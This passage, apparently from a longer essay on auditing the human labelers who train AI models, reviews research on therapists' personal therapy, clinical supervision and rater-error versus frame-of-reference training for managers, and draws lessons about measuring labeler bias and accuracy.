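Råbu and Moltu doubt that anybody can isolate the effect of a therapist's own therapy on their work with patients. A therapist who had therapy in 2020 may treat a patient in 2025, and courses, reading, clinical supervision and the therapist's private life may all have had an influence in between. These influences do make the effect hard to detect, but random assignment can deal with them because they should be similar on average in both groups. The obstacle is therefore practical, since a trial would need many therapists and several years.

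### How much there is to gain

Any method of improving therapists has more to offer if therapists differ greatly in their results. Researchers measure these differences with a form of the intraclass correlation:

therapist effect = variance between therapists / (variance between therapists + variance between patients of the same therapist)

A therapist effect of 5% means that differences between therapists account for 5% of the variation in how patients fare. The rest comes from differences among patients of the same therapist, including chance and measurement error.

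*A systematic review of therapist effects* (Johns, Barkham and colleagues, 2019) covered 20 studies and found that differences between therapists accounted for a weighted average of 5% of the variation in patients' outcomes. The average was 8.2% in the three randomized trials and 2.4% in university counseling services. *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors* (Saxon, Firth and Barkham, 2016) put the figure at 5.8% in a large set of records from routine care. A smaller report from 1974 found a much larger difference between two therapists who treated emotionally disturbed adolescents. Four of one therapist's 15 patients later developed schizophrenia, compared with 11 of the other's 13.

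The square roots of these shares give the effects in standard deviations. If therapists account for 5% of the variance, a therapist who is one standard deviation above average, or better than about five in six colleagues, adds 0.22 standard deviations to the average patient's outcome. At 8%, the gain is 0.28. These effects are small for one patient but add up over a career.

Personal therapy could explain only part of that. Suppose it explained a tenth of the differences between therapists, or 0.5% of all variation in outcomes. If half of the therapists had been in therapy, those therapists' patients would do about 0.14 standard deviations better than the other patients. A trial in which each therapist treated ten patients would need roughly 230 therapists and 2,300 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The studies in an influential 2013 review of therapist effects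 had a median of nine therapists. A literature of such small studies could show no effect even if personal therapy had a worthwhile one.

The therapist effect also limits how closely a stable trait of therapists can correlate with the outcomes of individual patients. The limit is 0.22 for a therapist effect of 5% and 0.28 for one of 8%. The correlation of 0.39 between managing countertransference and outcome is above both. Small studies may have overstated it, or some may have averaged each therapist's results before calculating it, which permits higher values. The ratings may also describe how a therapist handled one patient, which no examination before treatment could measure.

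Therapist effects measure how much current therapists differ, so these calculations don't rule out a method that would improve all of them equally. The effects may also be larger in long treatments. Johns and colleagues cite a study in which the therapist effect was 2% for patients who had two sessions and 40% for those who had at least 20. Psychoanalysis lasts much longer, so an analyst's blind spots could matter more there than the averages suggest.

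However, a clinic might do more for its patients by spending the money on preventing dropout than on its therapists' therapy. In the records that Saxon and colleagues analyzed, each additional session was associated with about half a point more improvement on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Patients who left treatment early improved by six points less than those who completed it. Some may have left because they weren't improving, so keeping them in treatment might not recover all six points.

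### A randomized trial of self-awareness

At least one research group has randomly assigned therapists to a practice intended to make them more self-aware, though the practice was meditation, not therapy. In *Promoting Mindfulness in Psychotherapists in Training Influences the Treatment Results* (2007), Grepmair, Mitterlehner and colleagues studied 18 trainees at a psychosomatic hospital in Germany. Nine meditated with a Zen master from 7 to 8 each weekday morning before seeing patients, and the other nine were the control group. The researchers also randomly assigned the 124 inpatients to trainees and did not tell the patients about the meditation.

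After nine weeks, the patients of the meditating trainees had improved much more than the control group. On an index of overall distress, where 50 is the population average and 70 is strongly elevated, their mean score fell from 72.6 to 50.7, compared with a fall from 65.6 to 60.1 in the control group. Patients of the meditating trainees also reported that individual sessions gave them more help in understanding and solving their problems. The two groups of patients did not differ significantly in how they rated their relationship with the therapist.

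If this result held up, it would be strong evidence that a therapist's inner state affects patients and that training can change it. But the meditating trainees' patients began 7 points more distressed than the other patients, a gap that random assignment rarely produces in groups of this size. People with extreme scores tend to move toward the average when retested, which would exaggerate the difference in improvement.

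The effect is also improbably large. The gap of 9.4 points at the end of treatment is about 0.9 standard deviations and would account for some 18% of the variation in patients' final scores, more than three times what all differences between therapists usually explain. Yet these patients had only two individual sessions a week, alongside five group sessions and a full program of other treatments. On a different questionnaire, about how their experience and behavior had changed, the patients of the meditating trainees averaged 225 points and the others 209, where 168 means no change. This difference of about half a standard deviation is easier to believe, and since patients completed the questionnaire only once, the unequal starting scores affect it less directly.

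The trial's comparison is also not entirely clear. Grepmair and colleagues describe the control group as not meditating, but they also say that these trainees meditated at another time, so that neither group would know the purpose. If so, the trial tested the effect of meditating shortly before work.

An earlier study by the same group, *Promotion of mindfulness in psychotherapists in training* (2007), also found better results with meditation. It compared patients whom nine trainees treated before they took up meditation with patients they treated afterwards, so the trainees' growing experience could explain some of the improvement. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy points out that both studies tested one rather intensive method in the same hospital, and describes the findings in this field as inconsistent.

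Meditation may also work without producing the kind of self-knowledge Freud had in mind. An hour of it could leave a trainee calmer and more attentive without revealing that they avoid the subject of anger. That would help a profession worried about lapses of attention, but it would not show that therapists can find and correct their blind spots.

### What trainees gain, and what they hide

Most of what researchers know about personal therapy comes from asking therapists. *A qualitative meta-analysis examining the impact of personal therapy on clinical work* (Willemsen, de Condé et al., 2024) combined 21 interview-based and similar studies and sorted the reported effects into five groups, four of them helpful. Therapists said they had become more self-aware, learned techniques by experiencing them, gained confidence, and could support patients better because they had gone through the process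 themselves. The fifth group was harms from poor treatment or from personal problems that therapy had stirred up.

The evidence is less favorable where therapy is compulsory. Murphy and colleagues reviewed 16 studies with 139 trainees and found nearly as many hindering factors as helpful ones. This is a count of themes, so it doesn't mean that half of the trainees were harmed. Some of the harm would still have reached clients, because a few trainees felt too overwhelmed by their own therapy to give clients proper attention. Others struggled with the cost, or thought their therapist unprofessional but stayed because they feared losing the hours they needed for their course.

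Requiring therapy can also defeat its purpose. Some trainees held back because they suspected that their therapist was close to the training institute, or feared that the institute was using the therapy to assess them. One described keeping the sessions superficial and being determined not to let the therapist into anything personal. Trainees have good reason to hide a weakness if they expect it to count against them, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason. An institute that wants honest self-examination therefore has to give up some of its power to use the results for screening. The French model gives up the most, since candidates have their analysis before the institute is involved, but the institute then learns little about what the analysis found or how good it was.

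Edwards describes research in which former students were convinced of the value of compulsory therapy, although many had been reluctant at the time. They may have needed distance to see what they had learned, but people who have spent a lot of money and effort on something also have a motive to believe it was worthwhile, so their hindsight is weak evidence. Other groups had less favorable opinions. Only 22% of 95 senior psychiatric trainees in Australia and New Zealand considered personal therapy essential, and 15 of 25 British psychotherapy registrars reported negative effects, including psychological distress and strain on their marriages or families.

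British professional bodies have loosened their rules on personal therapy for trainees. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy stopped requiring it in 2005, though half of the courses covered by a 2013 review still did. The British Psychological Society's counseling psychology division kept its requirement but removed the minimum number of hours in 2015. Murphy and colleagues recommend that courses use therapy to teach trainees what treatment is like, not to repair their defects before they start work. They found support for the idea that therapy develops self-awareness, but could not conclude that it makes the public safer. They argue that courses should identify unsuitable applicants at recruitment.

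That advice gives up much of Freud's original argument. Learning how it feels to be a patient is useful to a therapist, but it is a different benefit from removing blind spots, and one that a person who scores chatbot answers would hardly need.

### Passing on the analyst's outlook

A training analysis depends on the judgment of the training analyst, who has biases too. Critics have long objected that candidates adopt their analyst's outlook instead of gaining a clearer view of their own. The British psychoanalyst Juliet Mitchell thought training analysis froze people in an identification with the analyst. Disputes over who should train analysts have repeatedly split the profession. British analysts settled theirs in the 1940s only by creating separate training programs within one society. In France, critics accused Jacques Lacan of exploiting his patients' attachment to build a personal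 following, and the international association refused to recognize his teaching as a qualification.

In the studies that Murphy and colleagues reviewed, trainees treated their own therapists as professional models and copied parts of their manner and technique. Råbu and Moltu found the same among 29 Norwegian therapists, many of whom kept their own therapist in mind as a model they could draw on when working with patients.

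The best reply to the objection that trainees simply reproduce their own therapists is that trainees choose what to copy. The Norwegian therapists used good experiences as inspiration and bad ones as reminders of how they did not want to behave. One therapist in the research that Edwards reviewed decided never to touch patients after their own therapist had massaged their shoulders.

This reply works for conduct that trainees notice and dislike, but not for a blind spot they share with their analyst, because neither will notice anything to reject. If an analyst sees every quarrel with authority as a sign of childhood conflict, and the trainee already leans that way, the analysis may strengthen the habit while both believe they have examined it. An AI developer faces a similar risk if it keeps only labelers who agree with its own researchers.

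Letting candidates choose analysts from outside the institute, as in the French model, reduces the risk that one school's assumptions will spread through a whole cohort, but it can't remove assumptions that most analysts hold. The outlook that a strict training would pass on also has no clear advantage for patients. Heinonen and Nissen-Lie cite Swedish research on long treatments in which therapists with classical psychoanalytic attitudes, such as a belief in neutrality, did no better than those who also valued kindness and support.

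When Råbu and Moltu analyzed their interviews with therapists, they noticed a shared blind spot. Interviewer and therapist had often quickly agreed that personal therapy was useful, without discussing it further. Six psychologists from the project then wrote accounts of their own experiences as patients and questioned one another about them before the team continued with the interviews. The exercise gave them a fuller description of how therapists use their therapy. But all six were experienced therapists and psychotherapy researchers, and a skeptic from outside the profession might have asked different questions.

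## Supervision of psychotherapists

Clinical supervision deals with a therapist's work during ongoing treatment, while personal therapy deals with the therapist as a person. The therapist regularly meets a senior colleague, describes recent sessions or plays recordings of them, and gets feedback and advice. Many countries require supervision during training.

Suppose a therapist changes the subject whenever a patient gets angry. Personal therapy might uncover the reason, but only if the therapist's own discomfort with anger comes up. A supervisor who watches a recording can notice the change of subject and mention it before the next session. Supervision therefore resembles an audit of a labeler's everyday work more than personal therapy does, although supervisors look at everything a therapist does, not only at biases.

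Supervisors also help decide who may join the profession. *Exploring influences of supervision on psychotherapists professional development* cites a standard definition of supervision as an evaluative, hierarchical relationship in which the supervisor is a gatekeeper. Supervisees therefore have a reason to hide their mistakes, as trainees in compulsory therapy do. Supervisor and supervisee can also collude to avoid awkward subjects, as Milne (2014) describes in *Beyond the “Acid Test”*.

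Recordings make a supervisor less dependent on what the therapist chooses to report. Some supervisors watch sessions live. In "bug-in-the-eye" supervision, they type comments that appear on a monitor only the therapist can see.

Closer observation has not clearly led to better results. *Clinical supervision of the treatment of depression* (Simpson-Southward, 2019) describes an American study of 48 counseling students and their volunteer clients. The clients' working relationship with their counselor improved slightly more when supervisors watched sessions later on video than when they watched live. A German study of 23 qualified therapists found no difference between delayed video and live supervision through on-screen messages ("bug-in-the-eye"). The therapists' rated competence declined during treatment in both groups.

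### Effects on therapists and patients

The most complete evidence comes from *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025). It reviews 32 studies with 1,614 supervised therapists and pools 13 of the studies in three meta-analyses. These estimate the effect of supervision on therapists' competence, including their knowledge and skills; on the therapeutic alliance, which is the working relationship between therapist and patient; and on patients' symptoms, where a negative effect means fewer symptoms.

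| Outcome | Overall effect size (95% confidence interval) | Against no supervision | Against another form of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists' competence | 0.47 (−0.14 to 1.07) | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Therapeutic alliance | 0.52 (−0.24 to 1.27) | 1.12 | 0.05 |
| Patients' symptoms | −0.24 (−0.48 to 0.00) | −0.28 | −0.11 |

All three overall effects favor supervision, but their intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with no effect. The overall figures combine two kinds of study. Some compared supervision with no supervision, which tests whether it works at all. Others compared two forms of supervision, often differing only in technique, such as live feedback and delayed video, and these will show no difference if both forms help equally.

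The effects of supervision on competence and alliance were large and statistically significant in comparisons with no supervision, but close to zero in comparisons with other forms of supervision. The large effects come from only three comparisons for competence and four for alliance, and the difference between the two types of comparison was not itself significant. The results therefore only tentatively suggest that supervision helps therapists and that its format matters little.

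The amount of supervision may matter too. When Schreyer and colleagues left out studies with fewer than three supervision sessions, the effect on competence rose to 0.74 (interval 0.20 to 1.29). Two of the excluded studies compared one form of supervision with another, and the form under study had worse results. Both also involved university students, so the small number of sessions may not explain those results.

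The effect on symptoms was much smaller, and it was not statistically significant even when supervision was compared with no supervision. If the effect is real, the average patient of a supervised therapist ends up with fewer symptoms than about 59% of the other patients. That would be worthwhile, given that supervision averaged only nine sessions in these studies.

Schreyer and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for all three outcomes. Only three of the 16 randomized trials in their review had a low risk of bias. The studies also measured different things, sometimes with scales the researchers had created themselves, and some relied on therapists' ratings of their own abilities.

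Simpson-Southward had found a similar pattern in an earlier meta-analysis of 15 studies. Supervision had a moderate effect on therapists (0.56, interval 0.12 to 0.99) and a small, uncertain one on patients (0.22, interval −0.11 to 0.55). Some of the same studies appear in both reviews, so their findings are not fully independent. Simpson-Southward also included studies without a control group and estimated how much their participants would have changed anyway.

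### A randomized trial with depressed patients

The best evidence that supervision can help patients comes from a trial by Bambling and colleagues (2006), which Watkins (2012) summarizes in *Educating Psychotherapy Supervisors*. The trial involved 127 experienced therapists, 40 supervisors and 120 patients with major depression. The therapists took a 16-hour workshop in problem-solving therapy, a brief treatment, and then gave each patient eight sessions of it.

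The researchers randomly assigned patients to one of three conditions. In two of them, the therapist had eight supervision sessions about the alliance, focused either on skills for building it or on what was happening between therapist and patient. In the third, the therapist had no supervision.

Patients of supervised therapists reported a better alliance with their therapist, fewer symptoms and more satisfaction with their treatment, and they were less likely to drop out. The two versions of supervision worked equally well.

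This design avoids the self-selection that spoils most research on personal therapy, since neither patients nor therapists chose whether supervision took place. Its main weakness is that supervised therapists also had a supervision session before treatment began. Watkins lists this session as a possible confound because it could have produced some of the benefit without any review of ongoing work. The supervisors' and therapists' enthusiasm for the approach could also have contributed.

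Dropout makes the effect on symptoms harder to measure. Simpson-Southward gives the number of patients as 103, perhaps because the others left early. Judged by the patients who remained, unsupervised treatment would look better than it was if its patients tended to leave when they were doing badly, and worse if they left because they had recovered.

Other trials have been less encouraging. In one, 24 mental health nurses took a four-day course and then supervised groups of colleagues for a year, with no detectable benefit for patients. In another, which Schreyer and colleagues included, supervisors and therapists listened to recordings of treatment together. The therapists' patients did about as well as those whose therapists had no supervision, possibly because listening left less time to discuss the cases.

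A trial by Andersson and colleagues found slightly worse results for supervised cases. It randomly assigned patients, rather than therapists, to supervision, so the same therapist could discuss one patient with a supervisor and treat another without supervision. If the therapist applied the advice to both patients, both would benefit, and comparing them would not reveal the benefit. A trial of feedback for labelers could have the same flaw if it compared labels that a person had received feedback on to the same person's other labels.

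### What differences between supervisors can show

In a much larger study, *Supervisor variance in psychotherapy outcome in routine practice* (2016), Rousmaniere and colleagues examined whether it matters who the supervisor is. They analyzed the results of 6,521 clients treated by 175 trainees, who worked under 23 supervisors. Differences between supervisors accounted for less than 1% of the variation in clients' outcomes. Whipple and colleagues repeated the study in 2020 and again found less than 1%. FORRT, an organization that tracks replications, lists this as a successful replication.

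The figure doesn't show that supervision itself contributes little to clients' progress, although the psychologist Daryl Chow interprets it that way in the interview *Daryl Chow on Reigniting Clinical Supervision*. If every supervisor improved the results of their trainees' clients by half a standard deviation, supervision would be very valuable, but the supervisor effect would be zero because all the supervisors would be equally good. The effect would also be zero if they were all equally useless. Because every trainee had a supervisor, the analysis can't distinguish between these cases.

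The result suggests that choosing supervisors more carefully would gain little. A supervisor who is one standard deviation better than average would improve the average client's outcome by at most 0.1 standard deviations, compared with about 0.22 for a therapist. A clinic would therefore improve outcomes more by screening therapists than by screening supervisors, assuming it can tell in advance who will do well.

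These figures also would not reveal any fault that supervisors share, just as agreement between raters can hide a shared bias. There are signs of such faults. Watkins complains that supervisors typically get little or no training in supervision. Simpson-Southward cites research in which supervisors overestimated their supervisees' abilities.

Simpson-Southward also asked supervisors of cognitive behavioral therapists how they would guide the treatment of fictional cases of depression. The supervisors tended to emphasize therapeutic techniques less when the therapist was an anxious woman, or when they themselves were more anxious. These were answers to a questionnaire, and real supervision may differ. But they suggest that supervisors can introduce biases, so a senior rater who reviews other people's labels may need an audit as well.

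### Why better skills may not help patients much

Many researchers call patients' improvement the "acid test" of supervision. Milne objects that it is a poor test if used alone, because a benefit has to pass through several steps:

1. Supervisors learn how to supervise.
2. They supervise in the way they learned.
3. Therapists learn something from it.
4. Therapists apply it with patients.
5. Patients get better as a result.

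If patients don't improve, the problem could be at any step. The supervisor may have been bad at the job, or the therapist may have understood the advice but never used it. A researcher who measures only symptoms can't tell which step to fix, so Milne recommends checking each one.

Checking only the early steps would also mislead, because the link between skill and recovery is weak. Schreyer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which neither therapists' competence nor how closely they followed the treatment method was related to patients' outcomes. A smaller meta-analysis found that competence was slightly related to outcomes but following the method was not. In Bambling's trial, patients did no better when therapists kept more closely to problem-solving therapy. Milne describes a more favorable study, in which carefully trained supervisors got therapists to follow the treatment more closely,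 which predicted better outcomes.

Even a large gain in skill can produce only a modest gain for patients. Suppose competence explains a quarter of the differences between therapists. Its correlation with their effectiveness is then the square root of a quarter, or 0.5. With the figure of 0.22 for therapists, the gain of 0.95 that Schreyer and colleagues found against no supervision would be worth:

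0.95 × 0.5 × 0.22 ≈ 0.10 standard deviations

A trial would need more than 3,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit that small, and Bambling's trial had 120. Small trials can detect large changes in therapists but not the small improvements in patients that follow, which may partly explain why the results for therapists and patients differ.

The measured effect on symptoms was more than twice that estimate. The measured effect may be too high, or supervision may also help in ways that tests of competence don't capture. For example, a supervisor may notice that a particular patient is getting worse, or suggest how to keep someone from dropping out. That would help the patient even if the therapist learned nothing that applied to other patients.

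The evidence that skills improve more than outcomes is also weaker than the averages suggest. In Schreyer and colleagues' overall results, the effect on competence is about twice as large as the effect on symptoms, but its interval is so wide that the true effects could be equal. The difference is larger when supervision is compared with no supervision, where competence improved by 0.95 and symptoms by only 0.28. Simpson-Southward's results similarly show a clear effect on therapists and an uncertain one on patients.

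Differences between trainees and qualified therapists raise further doubts about whether the skills therapists gain from supervision help their patients. In Simpson-Southward's analysis, supervision had a large effect on trainees (0.79) but almost none on their patients (0.05). For qualified therapists, the effect was 0.24 on the therapists and 0.46 on their patients. If patients benefited mainly because their therapists became more skilled, the trainees' patients should have gained more. These figures are only weak evidence because they come from four to six studies each and vary widely.

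In a small study, Reese and colleagues followed 28 trainee therapists and 95 clients for a year. In one group, supervisors and trainees used regular reports from clients on how they were doing. Trainees in both groups became equally confident in their abilities, but clients did better in the group that used the reports. A later study of 44 trainees and 195 clients found no such benefit from the reports, so it is unclear whether they help. Either way, the trainees' confidence in the first study would have been a poor measure of how much their clients gained.

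This weakens the fourth claim in the case for auditing overseers, that reducing their biases improves the model. An audit might raise a labeler's score on a test without changing their labels at work, or it might change the labels without much effect on the model trained on them. Less of the audit's effect may be lost than seems to be lost with supervision in psychotherapy, because patients recover or get worse for many reasons besides their therapist, whereas a reward model learns directly from the labels.

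Developers can also test the last step more directly than clinics can, since clinics have no two identical patients to compare. A developer can train one copy of a model on labels from audited overseers and another on labels from unaudited overseers, then compare how strongly each shows the bias.

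## Managers trained to rate staff performance

Managers who rate their staff have a narrower task than clinical supervisors, and it is closer to a labeler's because they give somebody's work a numerical score. Companies use these scores to decide on pay and promotion, so psychologists have spent decades trying to make them more accurate. Redesigning the rating forms made little difference, and most of the effort went into training the raters.

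This research has an advantage over research on therapists because researchers can check whether a rater who shows less bias after training is also more accurate. They can film an actor playing a manager, ask experts to score the film, and measure how far each rater's scores are from the experts'.

### Leniency and halo

Leniency means scoring people too high. Halo means letting one trait or an overall impression influence the scores for everything else. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* repeats an example from the psychologist Edward Thorndike, in which one judge rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's scores for intelligence correlated 0.51 with those for physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. Intelligent cadets are unlikely to have been that much better built than the others, so the judge probably marked some of them up on everything.

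A high average rating suggests leniency, and similar scores for different skills suggest halo, but neither measure accounts for how well people actually did. A strong team should have a high average, and some employees really are good or bad at most of their job. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993) concluded that researchers had not managed to separate halo errors from real similarities between a person's skills. They proposed that applied studies stop using halo measures to judge ratings.

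### Two ways to train a rater

In rater error training, a trainer warns people about these patterns. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, includes the script for a 90-minute session:

1. The trainer announces that the manager in the first film is very good at dealing with a difficult subordinate.
2. Trainees watch the film and score the manager from 1 to 7 on skills such as resolving conflict.
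3. The trainer writes the scores on a flipchart and looks for people who gave similar scores for every skill. Those who scored the manager high because of the announcement have just demonstrated halo.
4. The group discusses how to avoid halo, for example by looking for both strengths and weaknesses. The trainer also warns against staying near the middle of the scale.
5. Trainees score a second film, and the trainer uses the results to explain leniency and the mistake of judging one person against the last.

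Frame-of-reference training teaches a shared standard instead. Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond rating accuracy*, describe a 45-minute version:

1. The trainer hands out the rating scales and reads the definition of each skill aloud.
2. The trainer describes behavior that belongs at different points on each scale. On the scale for developing staff that Pulakos used, a manager who shows little interest in the subordinate's career belongs near the bottom, and one who sets up a specific development program belongs near the top.
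3. Trainees score a practice film of somebody who is good at some skills and poor at others.
4. The trainer writes their scores on a whiteboard, and the group discusses the differences.
5. The trainer explains which score the person should have received for each skill, and why.

Error training resembles self-examination, since raters have to watch for their own leanings. Frame-of-reference training is a form of calibration.

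### Effects on accuracy

Pulakos compared the two methods using films from Borman's 1977 paper, *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*. Actors played managers of varying ability, and 14 expert judges scored each performance. The judges agreed closely (median ICC of 0.97), and Borman used their average scores as the "true scores". Pulakos randomly assigned 108 students to four groups, and the students then rated six films. Pulakos called the second method accuracy training, but later researchers count it as frame-of-reference training.

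| Training | Average distance from true scores | Correlation with true scores | Average leniency | Spread of scores across skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 0.68 | +0.27 | 0.95 |
| Error training | 1.22 | 0.77 | +0.38 | 1.30 |
| Frame-of-reference training | 0.92 | 0.84 | −0.01 | 0.90 |
| Both, in the same 90 minutes | 1.06 | 0.77 | −0.03 | 1.18 |

The correlations, converted here from the study's transformed averages, show how well raters could tell which managers were better at a given skill. The spread is the standard deviation of the scores a rater gave one manager, so a low value would normally suggest halo.

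Error training clearly reduced halo. Without it, raters' scores for different skills rose and fell together much more than the true scores did, and with it that excess almost disappeared. But training brought their scores only 0.11 points closer to the true ones, a gain that could have been chance. Their scores did correlate better with the true scores, so the training helped raters rank managers more than it helped them choose the right score.

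Frame-of-reference training reduced the average distance from the correct scores by almost a third. It also removed leniency, although the trainer never mentioned it. Error training warned raters about leniency but had no significant effect on it. The most accurate group also had the least spread in its scores, so an auditor who treated low spread as a sign of halo would have suspected that group most.

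Adding error training to frame-of-reference training made the correlation significantly worse. Several students who had both kinds of training said they had spread out their scores to "avoid the errors", even when they would have preferred more uniform ones. The combined session also covered twice as much material in the same time, which may have been too much.

Other experiments with error training had similar results. Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, trained some of 123 students and found that the training reduced halo but did not improve accuracy. Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, describes an earlier study in which Borman told managers to avoid halo. They then showed less of it, but there was no clear change in how well their ratings matched the true scores. In a 1980 experiment by Bernardin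 and Pence, error training made some ratings less accurate. Stamoulis's explanation is that raters learn a new habit of giving lower scores and varying them between skills, whether or not the person's work calls for it.

The evidence for frame-of-reference training is more favorable. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) pooled studies of four kinds of training, and *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the analysis with more than four times as many studies. Frame-of-reference training had an effect on accuracy of 0.83 in the first analysis and 0.50 in the second, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019). An effect of 0.50 means that the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters, compared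 with about 80% for an effect of 0.83. The lower estimate is probably the better guide because it comes from many more studies. Roch and colleagues also found that some types of accuracy improved more than others, so the effect depends on which type researchers measure.

### Why fewer errors can mean worse scores

One of the managers in Borman's films was weak at everything. A rater might give this manager a 2 for all five skills, then remember the warning about halo and look for differences between the skills.

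| Skill | True score | First scores | Scores after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structuring the interview | 2.79 | 2 | 4 |
| Building rapport | 1.50 | 2 | 1 |
| Resolving conflict | 2.07 | 2 | 2 |
| Developing the subordinate | 2.71 | 2 | 4 |
| Motivating the subordinate | 2.29 | 2 | 3 |
| **Average distance from true scores** | | **0.47** | **0.76** |

The first scores look like a typical case of the halo effect. The revised scores look more discriminating and put the skills in roughly the right order, but they are 60% further from the true scores because the rater noticed real differences and exaggerated them.

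The same advice would have helped raters judge another manager. In the first film Pulakos showed, the manager's true scores were 3.31, 3.69, 5.69, 6.08 and 5.77. A rater who gave this manager a 5 for everything would be off by 1.11 points on average, and one who gave 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6 would be off by 0.40. Raters need to know what good and bad performance look like to judge when to spread their scores, and they don't learn that from a list of errors.

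Over many raters and employees, these cases could largely cancel out. Murphy and Balzer (1989), in *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, tested whether they do by combining 10 studies with 1,096 raters. They correlated three error measures with four measures of accuracy. The error measures were halo, leniency and range restriction, which means using only part of the scale. The accuracy measures come from the psychologist Lee Cronbach and compare a rater's scores with the true ones in four respects:

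- the overall average
- the differences between employees
- the differences between skills
- each employee's particular strengths and weaknesses

The average correlation between error and accuracy was 0.05, so the two shared only 0.25% of their variation (0.05 squared). If a company used such a measure to pick the half of its raters who seemed least prone to error, only about 52% of them would be in the more accurate half, compared with 50% if it picked at random. Even that small gain assumes that less error went with greater accuracy.

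Murphy and Balzer also looked for circumstances in which error measures were more strongly related to accuracy, but found none. Even the 90th percentile of the correlations, corrected for imprecise measurement and restricted range, was 0.11. They advised against using error measures as a substitute for measuring accuracy.

Halo and leniency may still do harm, but the usual measures of them mix raters' mistakes with real facts about the people being rated, so they are a poor guide to either. Pulakos got somewhat better results by measuring leniency and halo against the true scores. Where these measures correlated significantly with accuracy, the average correlation was about 0.22. But an auditor who has true scores can measure accuracy directly.

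### Which parts of the training work

Frame-of-reference training combines a lecture on standards, practice and feedback. *Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) tested these parts separately against a more demanding control group than earlier studies had used. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on them improved it further. The lecture made raters agree more with one another but did not make them more accurate than the control group, so a company that measured only agreement would have wrongly credited the lecture with improving accuracy.

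*Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs*, a Virginia Tech thesis, found that feedback without a lecture improved some types of accuracy. But *The Effects of Rater Training and Practice and Feedback* (Cesare and Dickinson, 1995) found the opposite pattern. In that study, 99 students received frame-of-reference training, another kind of training or none, with zero, one or three practice films. Frame-of-reference training produced the most accurate ratings, and extra practice made no difference.

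The two results may be less contradictory than they look. Even without practice films, Cesare and Dickinson's frame-of-reference course lasted three and a half hours and included a discussion of the expert scores for a demonstration film. The untrained students practiced without feedback. The study also had only 11 people in each combination of training and practice, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Practice with feedback is therefore the best-supported part of the training, but the evidence that a lecture adds nothing comes mainly from one study.

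The training also has to suit the rating form. In *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* (1984), Pulakos trained 144 students either to judge the quality of a manager's behavior or to count how often specific behaviors occurred. Among students who rated quality, training in quality standards cut the average distance between their ratings and the true scores from 1.36 to 0.89. Among those who reported counts, the same training had no effect, while training in counting roughly halved the error. A labeler who has practiced scoring answers from 1 to 10 may need different practice before checking them for specific faults.

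Concrete descriptions probably help too. In Pulakos's first experiment, frame-of-reference training improved accuracy on only three of the five skills. Pulakos suspected the scales for the other two were vaguer. For example, trainees may have found it easier to recognize a specific development plan than warmth or support.

Bernardin and Buckley, who proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981, thought that raters with unusual standards would benefit most and that companies should identify them first. When Stamoulis tested this, the training improved accuracy overall, but those raters did not gain significantly more than the others. An audit to select only those raters for training, which companies might hope would save money, would therefore have added a cost without a demonstrated benefit.

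### How far the results apply

Most of these raters were students who scored short films of strangers soon after training. In Pulakos's first experiment, the gain from frame-of-reference training was almost two standard deviations, compared with 0.50 in Roch and colleagues' analysis. The experiment's conditions were unusually favorable because the training and test films showed managers dealing with the same subordinate.

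A company manager has to remember a year's work by people they know. They may also have reasons to score generously, such as avoiding an argument, and learning a standard would not remove those reasons. Labelers are more like the students in one respect, since they usually judge an answer while it is in front of them.

Studies with other raters have had mixed results. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested several courses on 85 students and 42 employees. People who had error training knew more about biases afterwards. In both samples, though, scores for job tasks were closest to the experts' after a course that combined error training with lessons on standards and observation. Error training may therefore do no harm as part of a broader course, contrary to what Pulakos found. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference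 training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect on how well the assessment tools worked.

*Do you see what I see?* (2026) used a different standard of accuracy, comparing ten graduate students' ratings of the behavior of 15 pupils on video with direct observation. Training reduced differences in severity between raters for disruptive behavior but not for academic engagement. Neither training nor a statistical correction for severity improved the overall accuracy of the scores, although ratings of how noisy the pupils were became more accurate. The result is tentative because there were so few raters, but it again suggests that bias can be reduced without making scores more accurate.

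The "true scores" are also open to question. Gorman and colleagues used the consensus of three graduate students experienced in assessment, and they acknowledge that experts sometimes disagree and that researchers define true scores in different ways. The problem is more serious for frame-of-reference training than for error training because it teaches trainees the experts' standard and then tests them against it. If the experts all overvalued confident managers, trainees would learn that bias and score as more accurate for adopting it. Gold labels from an AI developer's own staff carry the same risk, and qualified experts may disagree about the standard.

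### Auditing for bias without testing accuracy

Suppose an audit finds that a labeler gives high scores and tends to score helpfulness and accuracy alike. An auditor who has looked only at the labeler's ordinary ratings can't tell whether the labeler is careless or is careful and happened to receive good answers. Such an audit could remove accurate labelers and keep inaccurate ones whose scores have an acceptable average and spread.

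Giving labelers the list could make matters worse. They may learn to produce scores that look unbiased, as some of Pulakos's students did, and a second audit with the same measures would then show an improvement. The results for managers don't prove that labelers would do this, but they are a good reason to check accuracy before and after any warning about bias.

Murphy and Balzer's finding concerns patterns in ordinary ratings, where nobody has controlled the quality of the work, so it doesn't discredit every test for bias. With doctored pairs, such as the one with the padded answer about exercise, the auditor knows the correct judgment in advance. But these tests measure accuracy on only one narrow kind of item. A labeler could pass them and still misjudge medical advice or computer code, so an audit also needs gold labels for a sample of the ordinary work.

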